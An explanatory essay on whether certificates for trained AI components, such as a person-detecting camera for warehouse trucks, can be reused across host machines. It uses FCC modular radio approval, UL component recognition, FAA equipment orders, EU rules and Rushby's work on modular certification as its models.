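# Pre-certified AI components: what the radio-module model of approval can and cannot carry over

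## Certifying a part once and using it in many products

In product certification, an independent body examines a product against published requirements and states in writing that the product meets them. Certification covers finished goods, such as kettles and aircraft, and parts that manufacturers build into other products, such as switches, motors and power supplies. Washing-machine makers who buy a certified switch do not have to pay a laboratory to examine it from scratch, because the examination of the washing machine can start from the switch's certificate. Radio transmitters are also available as pre-approved modules. Makers of connected products can install these modules without having the transmitter approved again, provided they follow the conditions of the original approval.

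Companies have also begun to sell trained AI models as parts. Machine makers would avoid much repeated testing if one certificate were valid for a model in every machine that uses it. Whether that is possible depends on what the certificate covers.

A *component* is any part, physical or software, that goes into a larger product. A *module* is a component that is tested and certified on its own, so its maker can sell it to many product makers. The finished product around it is the *host*, and the company that builds the module into the host and sells the result is the *integrator*. When a forklift maker buys a certified camera system, the camera system is the module, the forklift is the host and the forklift maker is the integrator.

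### What a certificate asserts

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary standard, treats certification as the last of several steps. First, somebody states requirements for an object, which may be a product, a process, a set of data or a person. Somebody then gathers evidence about the object, for instance by testing it. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is adequate and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. The issuer makes a statement only after that decision. The statement is a certification if the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the object, and a declaration if the issuer is the supplier.

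A *certificate* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a described item meets stated requirements under stated conditions. A buyer can't assume that it covers other items, requirements or conditions.

The item is one particular design, and for software usually one particular version. The requirements are a finite list, and the certificate covers nothing outside it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element cannot give anyone confidence in the electrical safety of the pot, because somebody still has to check the heating element.

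The *conditions of use* are the limits on installation and operation within which the certificate holds. A power supply's conditions might include a maximum temperature, while an AI component's would have to include its *operating envelope*, the range of inputs and surroundings for which it has been tested.

European law already has a roughly similar certificate for AI. Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, which covers assessment by an outside body, required in its April 2026 wording the certificate to include the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for the certificate's validity and the data needed to identify the system.

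Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it, for example because the object it covers no longer meets the requirements.

### Parts, products and companies

Suppose the camera maker has no certificate and sends the forklift maker its own test report instead. The report is evidence, possibly good evidence, but testing, as Carnahan and Phelps point out, produces information about a product without attesting that the product meets its requirements. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the choice of tests or decided that the results are good enough. The supplier can make the attestation itself by signing a declaration of conformity, which is common where a faulty product would do little harm, or where authorities can penalise the supplier or get the product off the market.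 The main argument for involving an outside body here is that a forklift that fails to stop for a person can cause serious harm.

An outside body can certify a part or the whole machine, and the two are easy to confuse. UL Solutions, a US certification company, uses a "Recognized Component" mark for parts meant to go inside a larger product and a "Listed" mark for the end product. UL Solutions explains in *The UL Component Recognition Classification* that every recognised component comes with "conditions of acceptability", which may limit the housing, wiring or temperature, and that using the part outside them can void the certification. UL (2014) said more mildly that such use triggers further evaluation of the part. It also noted that UL can verify these conditions only once the component is inside an end product. When the part is certified, its conditions are therefore instructions to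 a company that may not yet have bought it.

Aviation separates approval of a part from approval to install it even more sharply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment and authorises manufacturers to produce equipment that meets them. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, this authorisation approves both the design and its production but does not permit anyone to install the equipment in an aircraft. Installation needs a separate approval, for which the applicant must show that the equipment meets the airworthiness requirements of the aircraft model it will go into. Because the first approval does not depend on where the equipment will be installed, a manufacturer can obtain it once and sell to many aircraft builders, but the approval cannot establish whether the equipment is safe in any one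 of their aircraft.

A machine made entirely of certified parts still needs further examination because safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby (2002) gave this standard explanation in *Modular Certification*. At that time, civil aviation authorities certified nothing smaller than a complete airplane or engine, although integrators would have liked to buy "pre-certified" components. Rushby argued that this was difficult because most certification effort goes into showing that the system stays safe when something fails, and for that an examiner needs to know which hazards the part and the host can pose to each other. Some of these hazards do not pass through any designed connection. Rushby's example was Concorde's tyres. In the crash of 2000, a tyre burst on take-off and a piece of it struck the wing, leading to the rupture of a fuel tank, which an examiner testing only the tyre would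 have had little reason to consider.

Another option is to certify the company that supplies the part. Management-system certificates, such as those under the quality standard ISO 9001, attest that an organisation runs its processes in a prescribed way. The equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual AI systems. A forklift maker can learn something from such a certificate about how its supplier works, but nothing specific about how often the supplier's detector misses people.

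In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot of company-level approval with nine makers of medical software. It planned to appraise each company's culture of quality and its ability to monitor its products in use, then streamline the review of individual products. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded that the approach was not practical under the agency's existing legal powers. Because this conclusion concerns legal limits and the pilot had very few eligible devices, it is weak evidence on whether appraising companies works. The pilot also gave FDA reviewers appraisal results in place of some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement of precertification or a full report, but a high-level summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for those who had not seen the appraisal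 process themselves. An integrator relying on someone else's certificate for a part is in much the same position as those reviewers.

The two kinds of approval can also be used together. Under *Annex VII*, the outside body examines the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of each AI system the provider wants to sell.

### What changes when the part is a trained model

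A *narrow AI component* is a trained model with one fixed task and a bounded set of outputs, such as "person present" or "no person present". It differs from a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can do many tasks. A narrow component looks like a promising candidate for certification because one can at least state its purpose.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules ("if the gate is open, cut power to the motor") and a reviewer can check each rule against a written specification. No such rule exists for recognising a person in an image. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) calls it a paradox that machine learning is most useful exactly where nobody can fully specify the task, and gives the example "what defines a human?" Engineers instead collect labelled images, and a training procedure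 adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The training data then stand in for the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the same account and adds that such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input.

In the usual person detector for machines, training ends before the product ships and the model stays fixed in operation. *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV, 2026), a German guide for operators of warehouse trucks, calls this "frozen AI". This matters for certification because a certification body can only describe an item that does not change.

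Examiners cannot read a frozen model the way they read code. Mathematical proof methods exist for some narrow properties, but the National Academies found that they do not scale to large networks. Examiners therefore have to test the model on images that were not used in training and count its mistakes. The count never falls to zero, and it can mislead because a model may give the right answer for a bad reason. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

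Kurzidem and colleagues built a person detector for a laboratory version of a production hall, where three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm that should stop when a person comes near. On 2,520 test frames containing 7,532 labelled people, the model missed 1,897, or about 25 percent. The team had filled the test set with hard cases, such as people hidden behind boxes or fully covered, so this figure does not estimate everyday performance. Their target was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which they proposed to reach by combining consecutive frames. If the model misses a person in each frame with probability 0.2518, independently of the other frames, it misses that person in nine consecutive frames with probability 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million.

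The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which the paper itself identifies as a weak point. Somebody who crouches to tie a shoelace is still crouching in the next frame, and a model that misses that pose will probably miss it again. A second problem is that the calculation compares a probability per nine-frame window with a limit per hour. If each approach to the robot counts as one window, the limit allows only about two approaches an hour. Testing the detector cannot show how often people approach the robot, because that depends on the factory.

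It also takes some care to define where an AI component ends. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) studies a detector that looks for one type of sign in video from a forward-facing camera on an aircraft. The paper defines the component as the model on its target hardware, together with the processing before and after it. One of the later steps confirms a sign only if enough of a run of 12 images contain a detection. The number 12 is based on how many detections the model makes per second and how quickly it must find the sign for the aircraft to stop in time, so the component already depends on the aircraft's braking. Under the Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV guide, a body certifying a person-detecting camera must similarly consider the model, hardware and software together.

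### A person detector for three machines

For example, a company might make a camera with a trained person detector inside, have an authorised body certify it once, and then sell it to makers of warehouse trucks, floor-cleaning robots and fenced robot cells (industrial robots that work behind a barrier). The camera outputs a single signal that indicates whether a person is in the zone. If someone is, the host machine slows down or stops.

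Similar products are on the market. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* presents one 3D camera with trained people detection for construction machinery, agricultural equipment, production lines and logistics, among other uses. The buyer sets the area to watch, the alert distances and the stop commands. Part of the appeal is that such systems can be more selective than older safeguards. A light barrier stops a machine when anything crosses the beam. In the system that Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes, the robot slows or stops only when a person approaches the critical zone, and carries on when another machine does.

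The stakes are probably highest when the host is a warehouse truck. Germany recorded 18,491 reportable accidents with industrial trucks in 2023, according to the statutory accident insurance figures in the Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV guide. Seven were fatal and 294 left somebody permanently unable to work. In 46.6 percent of cases, the truck crushed, struck or ran over the victim. A camera would not have prevented all of the accidents, since the total includes trucks that the operator pushes or walks beside.

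The truck maker receives the detector with a certificate and a list of conditions. It mounts the camera on a truck that the certifying body has never seen. It must then calibrate the system once, because the guide explains that the system judges distance from the camera's known position. It connects the output to its own brakes and sells the truck to warehouses that differ in their lighting, their racking and how people walk behind vehicles. The truck maker therefore has to determine what it may take as already proved and what it must prove again.

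## How a radio module is approved and what the host maker must still do

US regulators already divide this work for radio transmitters between the module maker and the integrator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates equipment that emits radio energy, mainly because a bad transmitter can interfere with other people's signals. Part 15 of its rules covers low-power transmitters that people may use without an individual licence, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios. Manufacturers must still get these transmitters certified before selling them. A laboratory measures the signal, and the FCC delegates the review of the results and the granting of the certificate to a private certification body.

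FCC engineers at first approved transmitters as modules only occasionally, to ease the burden on manufacturers. The FCC's notice *Part 15 Unlicensed Modular Transmitter Approval* (2000) then set general requirements for these approvals. The FCC issued the notice without public consultation, as CommLawBlog's *FCC Modestly Expands Modular Certification* (2007) pointed out. In 2007 the FCC turned the notice into a regulation, 47 CFR 15.212.

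The FCC (2007) reasoned that a published rule would give all manufacturers adequate notice of what a module needs, spare them a new approval each time they installed the same transmitter in a different product, and leave them freer to develop new kinds of radio. The agency also found that modules approved under the rule would not increase the risk of interference. That finding depends on eight requirements, most of which limit how a host can affect the transmitter inside it.

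### The eight requirements

The current eCFR text of *§ 15.212 Modular transmitters* requires a single modular transmitter to be completely self-contained, lacking only an input signal and a power source.

The radio parts need their own shielding, usually a small metal can over the circuit. An unshielded module might stay within the emission limits only because its host has a metal case, and exceed them in a plastic one. Stray energy could also get into the host's wiring, which would act as an antenna.

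If the module accepts data from the host, its inputs need a buffer. A transmitter carries data by varying a radio wave, and a host that sends data too fast or too strongly could make the wave vary more than the designers intended and spread the signal into neighbouring channels. The module must also regulate its own power supply, because the host's voltage may dip when a motor starts, and an unregulated transmitter could drift in power or frequency.

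Shielding, buffering and power regulation block the electrical routes by which a host could alter the module's transmission, so measurements on the module remain a good guide to how it will behave in a product that does not exist yet.

The antenna is harder to isolate. An antenna adds no energy, but it concentrates the signal in some directions, and engineers call the degree of concentration its gain. On the logarithmic decibel scale the relation is a simple sum:

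radiated power in the strongest direction (dBm) = power fed to the antenna (dBm) + antenna gain (dBi)

Replacing a 2 dBi antenna with an 8 dBi one makes the signal about four times as strong in the antenna's main direction, even though the module is unchanged. The FCC therefore approves every module together with an antenna. The module maker must either attach the antenna permanently or use a "unique" connector, so that an installer cannot easily fit a different one. The FCC can approve one module for several antenna types.

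The laboratory must test the module outside any other device to show that it complies without help from a host. Detailed conditions prevent the test setup from providing that help by accident. Power and data cables must be as long as in real use or, if that length is unknown, at least 10 centimetres, so that the module's case does not interact with the test equipment. The laboratory may put ferrites (magnetic sleeves that suppress noise on a cable) on those cables only if the module maker will sell them with the module. Any supporting equipment must be unmodified and commercially available.

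Each module carries an FCC identification number. If the host hides that number, the outside of the host needs a label such as "Contains FCC ID: XYZMODEL1" so that an inspector can trace the transmitter to the company that holds its approval. Since 2007 the number may appear on a screen instead, with a simple label on the host indicating that it contains a module.

The module must also meet any special rules that apply to a complete transmitter of its kind, and the application must include the maker's instructions explaining those rules. Jihad Hermes (2023), in *996369 D03 Module Integration Instructions & TCB Review*, a presentation by an FCC engineer to certification bodies, listed what the instructions should contain, including the permitted antennas, the conditions of use, the test modes and the steps an integrator must take to depart from them. Hermes reported that poor readability was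 the most common problem in the instructions module makers submitted. Other instructions lacked detail, contained disclaimers instead of directions, or copied earlier applications.

The eighth requirement concerns people's exposure to radio energy, which heats body tissue. The module maker must state in the application that the module meets the exposure limits, but the rule also requires compliance "in its final configuration". Exposure depends on how far the antenna is from a person, which the module maker does not control. In practice, the module maker states a minimum distance, often 20 centimetres, and the integrator must keep to it.

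Meeting all eight requirements costs money. The FCC acknowledged that a small manufacturer might have to add shielding or power regulation just to qualify, and left module approval optional. A company that plans to put its transmitter in only two or three products may find it cheaper to certify each product separately.

### Approval for particular hosts

A module that misses some of the requirements can still get a *limited* approval. Applicants must show by other means that the transmitter will comply in its conditions of use, and state how they will control the end product so that the whole product always complies. The FCC can restrict a limited approval to named host devices, to use at a certain distance from people, or to outdoor use. It can also limit the approval when the applicant has shown safe exposure only for particular products.

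Jim Szeliga (2023), in *KDB 996369*, another presentation from the FCC's laboratory, set out what has to make up for each gap:

| What the module lacks | What makes up for it |
|---|---|
| Shielding | An amendment to the module's approval, with new tests in the host |
| Buffered data inputs | A verification test in the integration instructions |
| Power regulation | Voltage regulation in the design of the host |
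| A fixed or unique antenna connection | Professional installation, with directions for the installer in the host's manual |
| Stand-alone testing | The same company makes the module and a series of similar hosts |

No module can avoid the labelling, instruction and exposure requirements.

A missing shield seems to be the most common reason for limited approval, according to the FCC's *Review of TCB PAG Submissions* (2024). It is also expensive, because the module maker must amend the approval to add each specific host (Szeliga, *KDB PUB 996369 Modules*, 2023). Hosts count as the same only if they belong to one series or are similar models with the same form, size and layout of components. The tests must confirm, among other things, that the module's main signal still complies and that the host's circuits do not pick up and radiate stray energy. The module maker may reduce the work by basing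 the test plan on a worst case, but it is still testing host by host, which module approval was supposed to avoid.

Limited approval also gives the module maker a responsibility that, as Hermes put it, "does not end with sale". The maker must make sure that the host compensates for whatever the module lacks.

A trained person detector resembles an unshielded module more than a shielded one. Its maker can regulate the power supply and keep the software unchanged, but the camera's position and lighting affect the input, and the maker cannot shield the detector from them. If the radio rules are a guide, a certificate for such a detector would tend to name the hosts or types of installation it covers. That would still save work for a truck maker that sells thousands of trucks of one design, but much less for fifty machine makers that each want a few detectors.

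### Modules in two halves

The 2007 rule also covers *split* modules, which were new at the time. One half is the radio front end, which includes the power amplifier and the antenna. The other is the control element, the hardware that runs the software controlling the radio. The two halves may sit in different places inside a laptop, which carries the signals between them.

The requirements for shielding and stand-alone testing don't fit this arrangement, so the FCC changed them. Only the front end needs a shield, because stray radio energy that reaches the control element is unlikely to affect what the device transmits. The connection between the halves must be digital, with a signal of at least 150 millivolts, so that it resists interference. The laboratory tests the two halves together, installed in a host that represents the intended use.

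A split module must not operate until it has verified that the FCC approved its two halves together. The manufacturer can do this with codes in the hardware or electronic signatures in the software, and must describe the method in its application. Integrators may combine a front end from one company with a control element from another, but somebody must then test and certify that combination, which gets its own identification number. The FCC declined to require a standard interface between the halves, reasoning that one could hold back a new technology. It handled these approvals itself until it had enough experience to instruct the private certification bodies.

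This could carry over to AI components fairly directly. An electronic signature could stop a person-detecting camera from loading any model except the version the certifying body tested. The signature would establish only that the right parts are present, not that the camera is mounted at the right height.

### What remains for the integrator

In the 2007 proceeding, the FCC declined to write into the rules that the host maker is responsible for meeting the conditions of a module's approval. The company that holds the approval keeps ultimate responsibility for them. However, if several approved modules interact and push the product over a limit, the integrator is responsible for the result, while each module maker remains responsible for its own module. An integrator that alters a module becomes responsible for it and must get a new authorisation.

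The FCC's practical advice for integrators is in document D04 of the KDB 996369 guidance series. The first version was the *Modular Transmitter Integration Guide* (2019). *Best Practices for Using Approved Modules*, a presentation by Tarek Elkholy from the test laboratory Nemko, lists largely the same duties under the second version as under the first, with a smaller frequency range for the check tests.

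A host usually contains processors and other digital circuits, which emit radio energy unintentionally. The module's approval does not cover these circuits, so the integrator must obtain whatever authorisation they need. For ordinary digital circuits, this can be a supplier's declaration. When measuring their emissions, the laboratory puts the radio in an idle or receiving mode if it can, so that the module's own signal does not affect the measurement.

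The integrator then switches the transmitters on and measures the product as a whole. The main concern is *spurious emissions*, signals outside the transmitter's intended frequencies. Some are harmonics, weaker copies of the signal at multiples of its frequency. Others appear only when two transmitters work at once and their signals mix in the electronics. The most important of these mixed signals have frequencies such as 2f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the transmitters' frequencies. A 2.4 GHz radio next to a 0.9 GHz radio could produce a signal at 2 × 2.4 − 0.9 = 3.9 GHz. A laboratory testing either module alone would not have found that signal. No emission from the combined product may exceed the highest limit that applies to any one of its transmitters.

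The 2019 guide recommended measuring emissions up to about ten times the highest frequency in use, with a ceiling of 40 GHz. Szeliga (2020), in *Module Publication Update*, reported that a committee of certification bodies had observed no emissions above the third harmonic. Laboratories had also already tested each device individually. The FCC therefore planned to reduce the range to about five times the highest frequency, and Elkholy gives that figure for the second version of the guide. For a product with dual-band Wi-Fi, this lowers the upper limit from 40 GHz to around 29 GHz. The FCC left open the option of raising the limit again if products at higher frequencies turn out to cause interference.

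Here the FCC could safely require less testing because engineers knew which new emissions tend to appear when a module is installed and roughly where in the spectrum to find them. A certifying body would need comparable knowledge of how installation makes a person detector fail before it could safely excuse machine makers from some of the detector's tests.

Integrators do not have to repeat the module maker's full set of tests or send the results of their check tests to the FCC. It is less clear whether they have to do the check tests at all. The 2019 guide calls testing "recommended" in its main text, but a footnote says a check for spurious emissions is necessary even with a single module. In April 2023 Szeliga described the D04 tests as recommended for a host with one transmitter and required when the module works alongside others. An integrator that skips the tests takes a risk whether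 or not they are required, because it is not allowed to sell a product that exceeds the limits, and a user whose device causes harmful interference must stop operating it until somebody fixes the problem.

If a module's approval is based on the power fed to the antenna, the module maker can have the approval amended to allow an antenna with more gain. If it is based on the strength of the radiated signal, a higher-gain antenna may be possible only with less transmitter power. For exposure to radio waves, FCC policy distinguishes *mobile* devices, which stay at least 20 centimetres from people, from *portable* ones, which people use closer to the body. The integrator must confirm that people will use the product at the distance in the module's instructions.

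### One Wi-Fi module in two products

Suppose the truck maker from the earlier example wants its warehouse trucks to report their battery level over Wi-Fi. It buys a dual-band module whose full modular approval covers mobile use at 20 centimetres or more with one listed type of antenna.

The truck maker's engineers read the integration instructions and the module's test report, which the FCC publishes on its website. They leave the module unmodified and fit the listed antenna on top of the frame above the driver's seat, half a metre from the driver's head. A laboratory tests the truck's digital electronics with the radio idle. It then has the module send a large file, so that it transmits almost continuously, and checks for spurious emissions up to about 29 GHz. This is a fairly small job because, according to In Compliance's *Host Integration of Pre-Certified Radio Modules*, the laboratory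 can concentrate on the worst cases from the original certification, checking the edges of the Wi-Fi bands and the harmonics. The truck maker adds a label with the module's number, files the results with its own records and starts selling, without applying to have the Wi-Fi transmitter certified again.

The trucks sell well, and the company decides to make an alarm that warehouse workers wear on their belts. It vibrates when a truck comes near. The engineers already know the Wi-Fi module, so they reuse it with the same antenna and software.

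The module has not changed, but its antenna is now about 2 centimetres from the wearer's body. The intensity of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from the antenna, so a simple estimate makes it 100 times as high at 2 centimetres as at 20. That formula is unreliable so close to an antenna, which is a reason to measure how much energy the body absorbs instead of calculating it. The module's approval does not show that the alarm is safe to wear. A spot check for interference would not reveal the problem either, because the alarm could pass every spurious-emissions test and still expose the wearer to too much energy.

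The company can ask the module maker to have the approval amended for the belt alarm, with a new exposure evaluation, take over the approval under its own identification number and apply for the amendment itself, or certify the entire alarm as a new product. It may not sell the alarm in the United States until it has done one of these. The FCC's *RF Exposure Updates* (2024) advised that certifying the whole host is often easier than using modules whose approvals need changing.

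Companies do make this mistake. Szeliga reported that US authorities had refused entry to imported body-worn products because they contained a mobile module. Szeliga's explanation was that the system's designers expected integrators to understand radio engineering and know the FCC's rules, but "times have changed". Early modules were self-contained units that plugged into a product. Many are now chips that the integrator solders onto its own circuit board, which takes more skill to do properly.

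It is hard to establish how often hosts with approved modules break the limits. Szeliga gave no number of refused products, and noted that outside the exposure policy, the rules do not require integrators to file their radio engineering work or even keep records of it. The system produces detailed public evidence about modules but very little about the products that contain them. Its use since 2000 shows that manufacturers find it worthwhile, but is weaker evidence that integrators keep to the conditions. Anyone who copies the model for safety equipment would have good reason to add the reporting it lacks.

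### The European alternative

The European Union allows reusable radio modules on the market but doesn't give a module's approval the same legal effect. Under its Radio Equipment Directive, a company that builds a radio module into a machine and sells the machine under its own name is the manufacturer of radio equipment. It must declare that the complete product meets the requirements on safety (including exposure), electromagnetic compatibility and use of the radio spectrum. The module maker's test reports go into the technical file as evidence. The manufacturer usually doesn't need an outside body to assess the product if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose.

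The engineers might do much the same work on the warehouse truck in the United States and the EU, reading the module's reports, following its instructions and measuring the finished truck. But in the United States, the truck maker can rely on the module's certificate for the transmitter as long as it keeps to the conditions. In the EU, the truck maker takes legal responsibility for the transmitter too, and must judge for itself whether laboratory tests of the module are good evidence about a radio on a truck.

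Elkholy notes that many other countries have no modular approval, and that China accepts it only for modules in household and information-technology equipment. If a country does not recognise a module's certificate, the manufacturer may still be able to reuse the module's test data there, but each product model needs its own certificate.

This makes the European arrangement a useful fallback for AI components. Even if no authority would accept a person detector's certificate as settled for every machine, machine makers could share the cost of one good set of tests. They would still have to argue, for each machine, that the results apply.

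### When approval depends on the supplier

An approved module can also become unusable even if its radio performance has not changed. The FCC maintains a Covered List of communications equipment that specified US government bodies have determined to be an unacceptable risk to national security. In 2022, the FCC stopped authorising equipment on the list. But an integrator could still install a module that the FCC had approved earlier, without retesting it, in a host that needed no certification itself.

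The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025) closed the gap by ending authorisation of listed modules and of any product that contains one, even if the agency had approved the module before. The agency reasoned that authorising a device containing a listed module amounts to authorising the module. The order also created a procedure for restricting older approvals of listed equipment. A restriction stops further imports and sales but lets owners keep using what they have. The rules took effect on 26 December 2025 (FCC, 2025). An FCC announcement (2025) named Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese manufacturers, as examples of companies whose modules the rules could affect.

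Most of the companies and trade associations that commented had opposed restrictions on component parts or wanted narrow ones. Commenters repeatedly objected that integrators, especially small ones, often do not know where their parts come from. An association of independent laboratories considered a focus on modules reasonable but warned that some producers would find it extremely difficult to trace them. Supporters of the rules answered that a module can give its maker access to the data passing through a device, even if the device carries another company's brand. A test of radio emissions would not detect this access.

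In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* extended the bar to "logic-bearing hardware components" from listed companies. The term includes any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second, which covers practically every processor. The FCC will refuse to authorise a device containing a listed company's component if it would have refused the same device from that company. Trade associations called the term vague, and the FCC responded by taking most of the definition from its existing rule on digital devices. The bar applies only to new authorisations and exempts applications that were already pending.

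Other entries on the list depend on where a product was made. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, with some exceptions, and the law firm Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) also mentions power inverters and advanced-robotics devices. The 2025 rules prohibited changes to equipment on the list, which would have blocked security updates for routers and drones that people already owned. The FCC waived the prohibition to let the updates continue, and the waivers now run until 2029.

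An integrator therefore needs more than a certificate number. It has to know who made the module and, increasingly, who made the chips in it, and to check again before each new application. The same would apply to a person-detecting camera with a listed company's processor, if the FCC would refuse such a camera from that company. Some commenters wanted the 2026 component bar to include software and firmware, but the FCC declined, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. A listed company's trained model running on another manufacturer's chip therefore falls outside the bar, although the agency has kept the question open.

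## The conditions under which a part's certificate holds inside a host

An integrator can skip most of the tests on an approved radio transmitter because what a laboratory measured on the bench stays true once the module sits inside a truck. The FCC's rules do not set out the reasoning in one place, but the requirements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A laboratory can measure the certified property at the module's boundary.
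2. The host can affect the module only through known channels.
3. The tests cover the worst that a host can send through those channels.
4. A failure of the module cannot spread beyond what the host can withstand.
5. The installed module is the one that the laboratory tested.

If all five premises are true, the module's test results carry over to every permitted host, and only the remaining host effects need testing. Radio engineers have made the premises true, or nearly true, by design. Where they could not, the FCC left the integrator responsible. Similar engineering would partly satisfy the premises for a person detector.

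### What a laboratory can measure at the boundary

A radio limit applies to what the module emits. The laboratory records the power at each frequency, and the result means the same whether the module later goes into a truck or a thermostat. Even for radios, integrators have to deal with two exceptions. Exposure depends on the distance to a person's body, which was the problem with the belt alarm, and two transmitters can produce a mixed signal that neither produces alone.

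A detector's answer is harmless until a machine acts on it, or fails to. A laboratory can measure how quickly the detector reports a person at a given distance, and how many people it misses in a given set of images. It cannot measure whether the machine will stop in time. A machine moving at speed v, with a delay t before it starts to brake and a deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

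Suppose the certificate states that the detector reports any standing adult 5 metres away within 0.3 seconds, ignoring that real detectors sometimes miss people. Including the distance travelled during that delay, a floor-cleaning robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in 0.8 metres. A warehouse truck moving at 4 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 5.2 metres, so it hits the person even though the detector met its certificate. The truck maker could cap the speed at 3.5 m/s, which shortens the distance to about 4.1 metres, but testing the detector alone could not have revealed the need for that cap.

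The first premise therefore holds for a claim about response time and fails for a claim about collisions. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* gives two tests for choosing claims. A property must be meaningful at the interface, so that someone can evaluate it locally, and meaningful in combination, so that the parts' properties together give a property of the system that someone can evaluate. Response time passes both tests, since the truck maker can put it directly into the formula. A miss rate is easy to measure but combines badly, because the number of collisions also depends on how often people step in front of the truck.

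### How the host reaches the module

Shielding, buffered inputs and a voltage regulator protect a radio from most of the ways a host could disturb it. A detector in a sealed camera, with its own processor and power supply, can have roughly the same protection.

If the company instead sells the model as software and the integrator runs it on the truck's main computer, another program could overwrite the detector's memory, hold the processor for too long or crowd the data bus. Rushby stresses that a component cannot guarantee its own protection against this. The computer system has to protect it by confining each program to its own memory and its own share of time, which avionics engineers call *partitioning*. A certificate for detector software would therefore need a condition about the computer as well as one about the camera.

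Partitioning does not address the lens, but that channel is at least known. Rushby also warns of overlooked interfaces that run through the "plant", engineers' term for the machine under control. When a truck brakes hard, its front end dips and tilts the camera, and a raised load can hide part of the aisle. The detector's output thus affects the next image it receives, which never happens when a laboratory tests it on recorded images.

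### Whether anyone can test the worst case

For a radio, "worst case" has a clear meaning. The supply voltage has a lowest and a highest permitted value, the data rate has a maximum, and among antennas of one type, the one with the most gain radiates most strongly. Engineers can learn a good deal about the middle of these ranges by testing at the ends.

Images have no such order. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal for verifying such systems part by part, gives the number of possible 1,000 by 600 pixel colour images as 256^(1000 × 600 × 3), which has more than four million digits. Almost all of these images are random noise that no camera will record. But nobody can list the rest, or tell which of two warehouse scenes is harder for a given model without testing the model on both.

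Testers have to assume that the model responds to an untested image much as it responds to similar tested ones, and that the collected images vary in all the ways that matter. The National Academies found that nobody can check the second assumption before deployment. Conventional software can have the same problem. Rushby mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because of differences from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

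A certifying body can narrow the problem by limiting approval to one series of trucks at one camera height, and could require a lamp on the truck so that the lighting varies less. The detector's maker could also add a second model that checks whether the scene is within the operating envelope and slows the truck if it isn't. The National Academies point out that this check will also make errors if it relies on learned vision. These measures make the tests more representative, but I would not expect any of them to produce a true worst case, and I would be suspicious of a certificate that claims one for camera images.

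### When the module fails

If the truck's Wi-Fi module dies, the truck stops reporting its battery level. If the module starts transmitting outside its limits, it interferes with other people's signals, but the truck keeps driving. The truck therefore needs almost no protection against the module's failures. It can also handle a person detector that stops working, by halting when the signal disappears. The dangerous failure is a wrong "no person" result, because the truck can't distinguish it from a correct one.

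Failures also made Rushby doubt modular certification. Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, and the physical separation kept most faults from spreading. Builders then began to run several functions on shared computers, which was cheaper and let the functions work together more closely, but removed that separation.

In the most general version of modular certification, one company certifies the part, another certifies the rest of the aircraft, and a third argument, which takes less work, joins the two. Rushby judged this too ambitious to have useful solutions yet. A broken part, like Concorde's tyre, can affect the aircraft in ways that bypass the interfaces engineers defined for normal operation. Restricting the idea to software doesn't solve the problem, because Rushby could see no way to certify control software separately from the thing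 it controls.

Rushby did think a narrower version workable. Suppose two programs, one for an engine and one for its thrust reverser, have each been through certification for the same aircraft, and the builder wants to know whether they are still safe on a shared computer. According to Rushby, one can endanger the other in only three ways:

- **Behavioural failure.** The reverser's software relies on data from the engine's software, has no independent backup, and does something hazardous when the data are wrong.
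- **Interface failure.** The engine's software does harm by a route other than the defined interface, for instance by corrupting the reverser's memory.
- **Function failure.** The engine's software lets the engine itself run out of control, and the reverser then cannot work safely however good its own software is.

If the truck's brakes depend on the detector alone, a missed person leads to a behavioural failure. In a function failure, the brakes don't work, so even a correct detection doesn't protect the person.

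Rushby's remedy has three requirements. Partitioning rules out interface failures. *Safe function* means that each component does its job safely under every combination of faults, in itself or its neighbours, that its designers specified it must survive. *Controlled failure* prevents a domino effect. To show this, the designers rank faults and guarantees in levels, with 0 for no failure and higher numbers for worse failures. They show that if everything inside a component and everything it receives from its neighbours is at level i or better, so is its output.

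A truck maker could apply the scheme like this. At level 0 the detector works normally. At level 1 the lens is dirty, the detector reports that it is unavailable, and the truck slows to walking pace. At level 2 the detector sends no signal and the truck stops. The brake controller should act when a time limit runs out and never wait for a reply, since Rushby advises against letting one component control another's progress.

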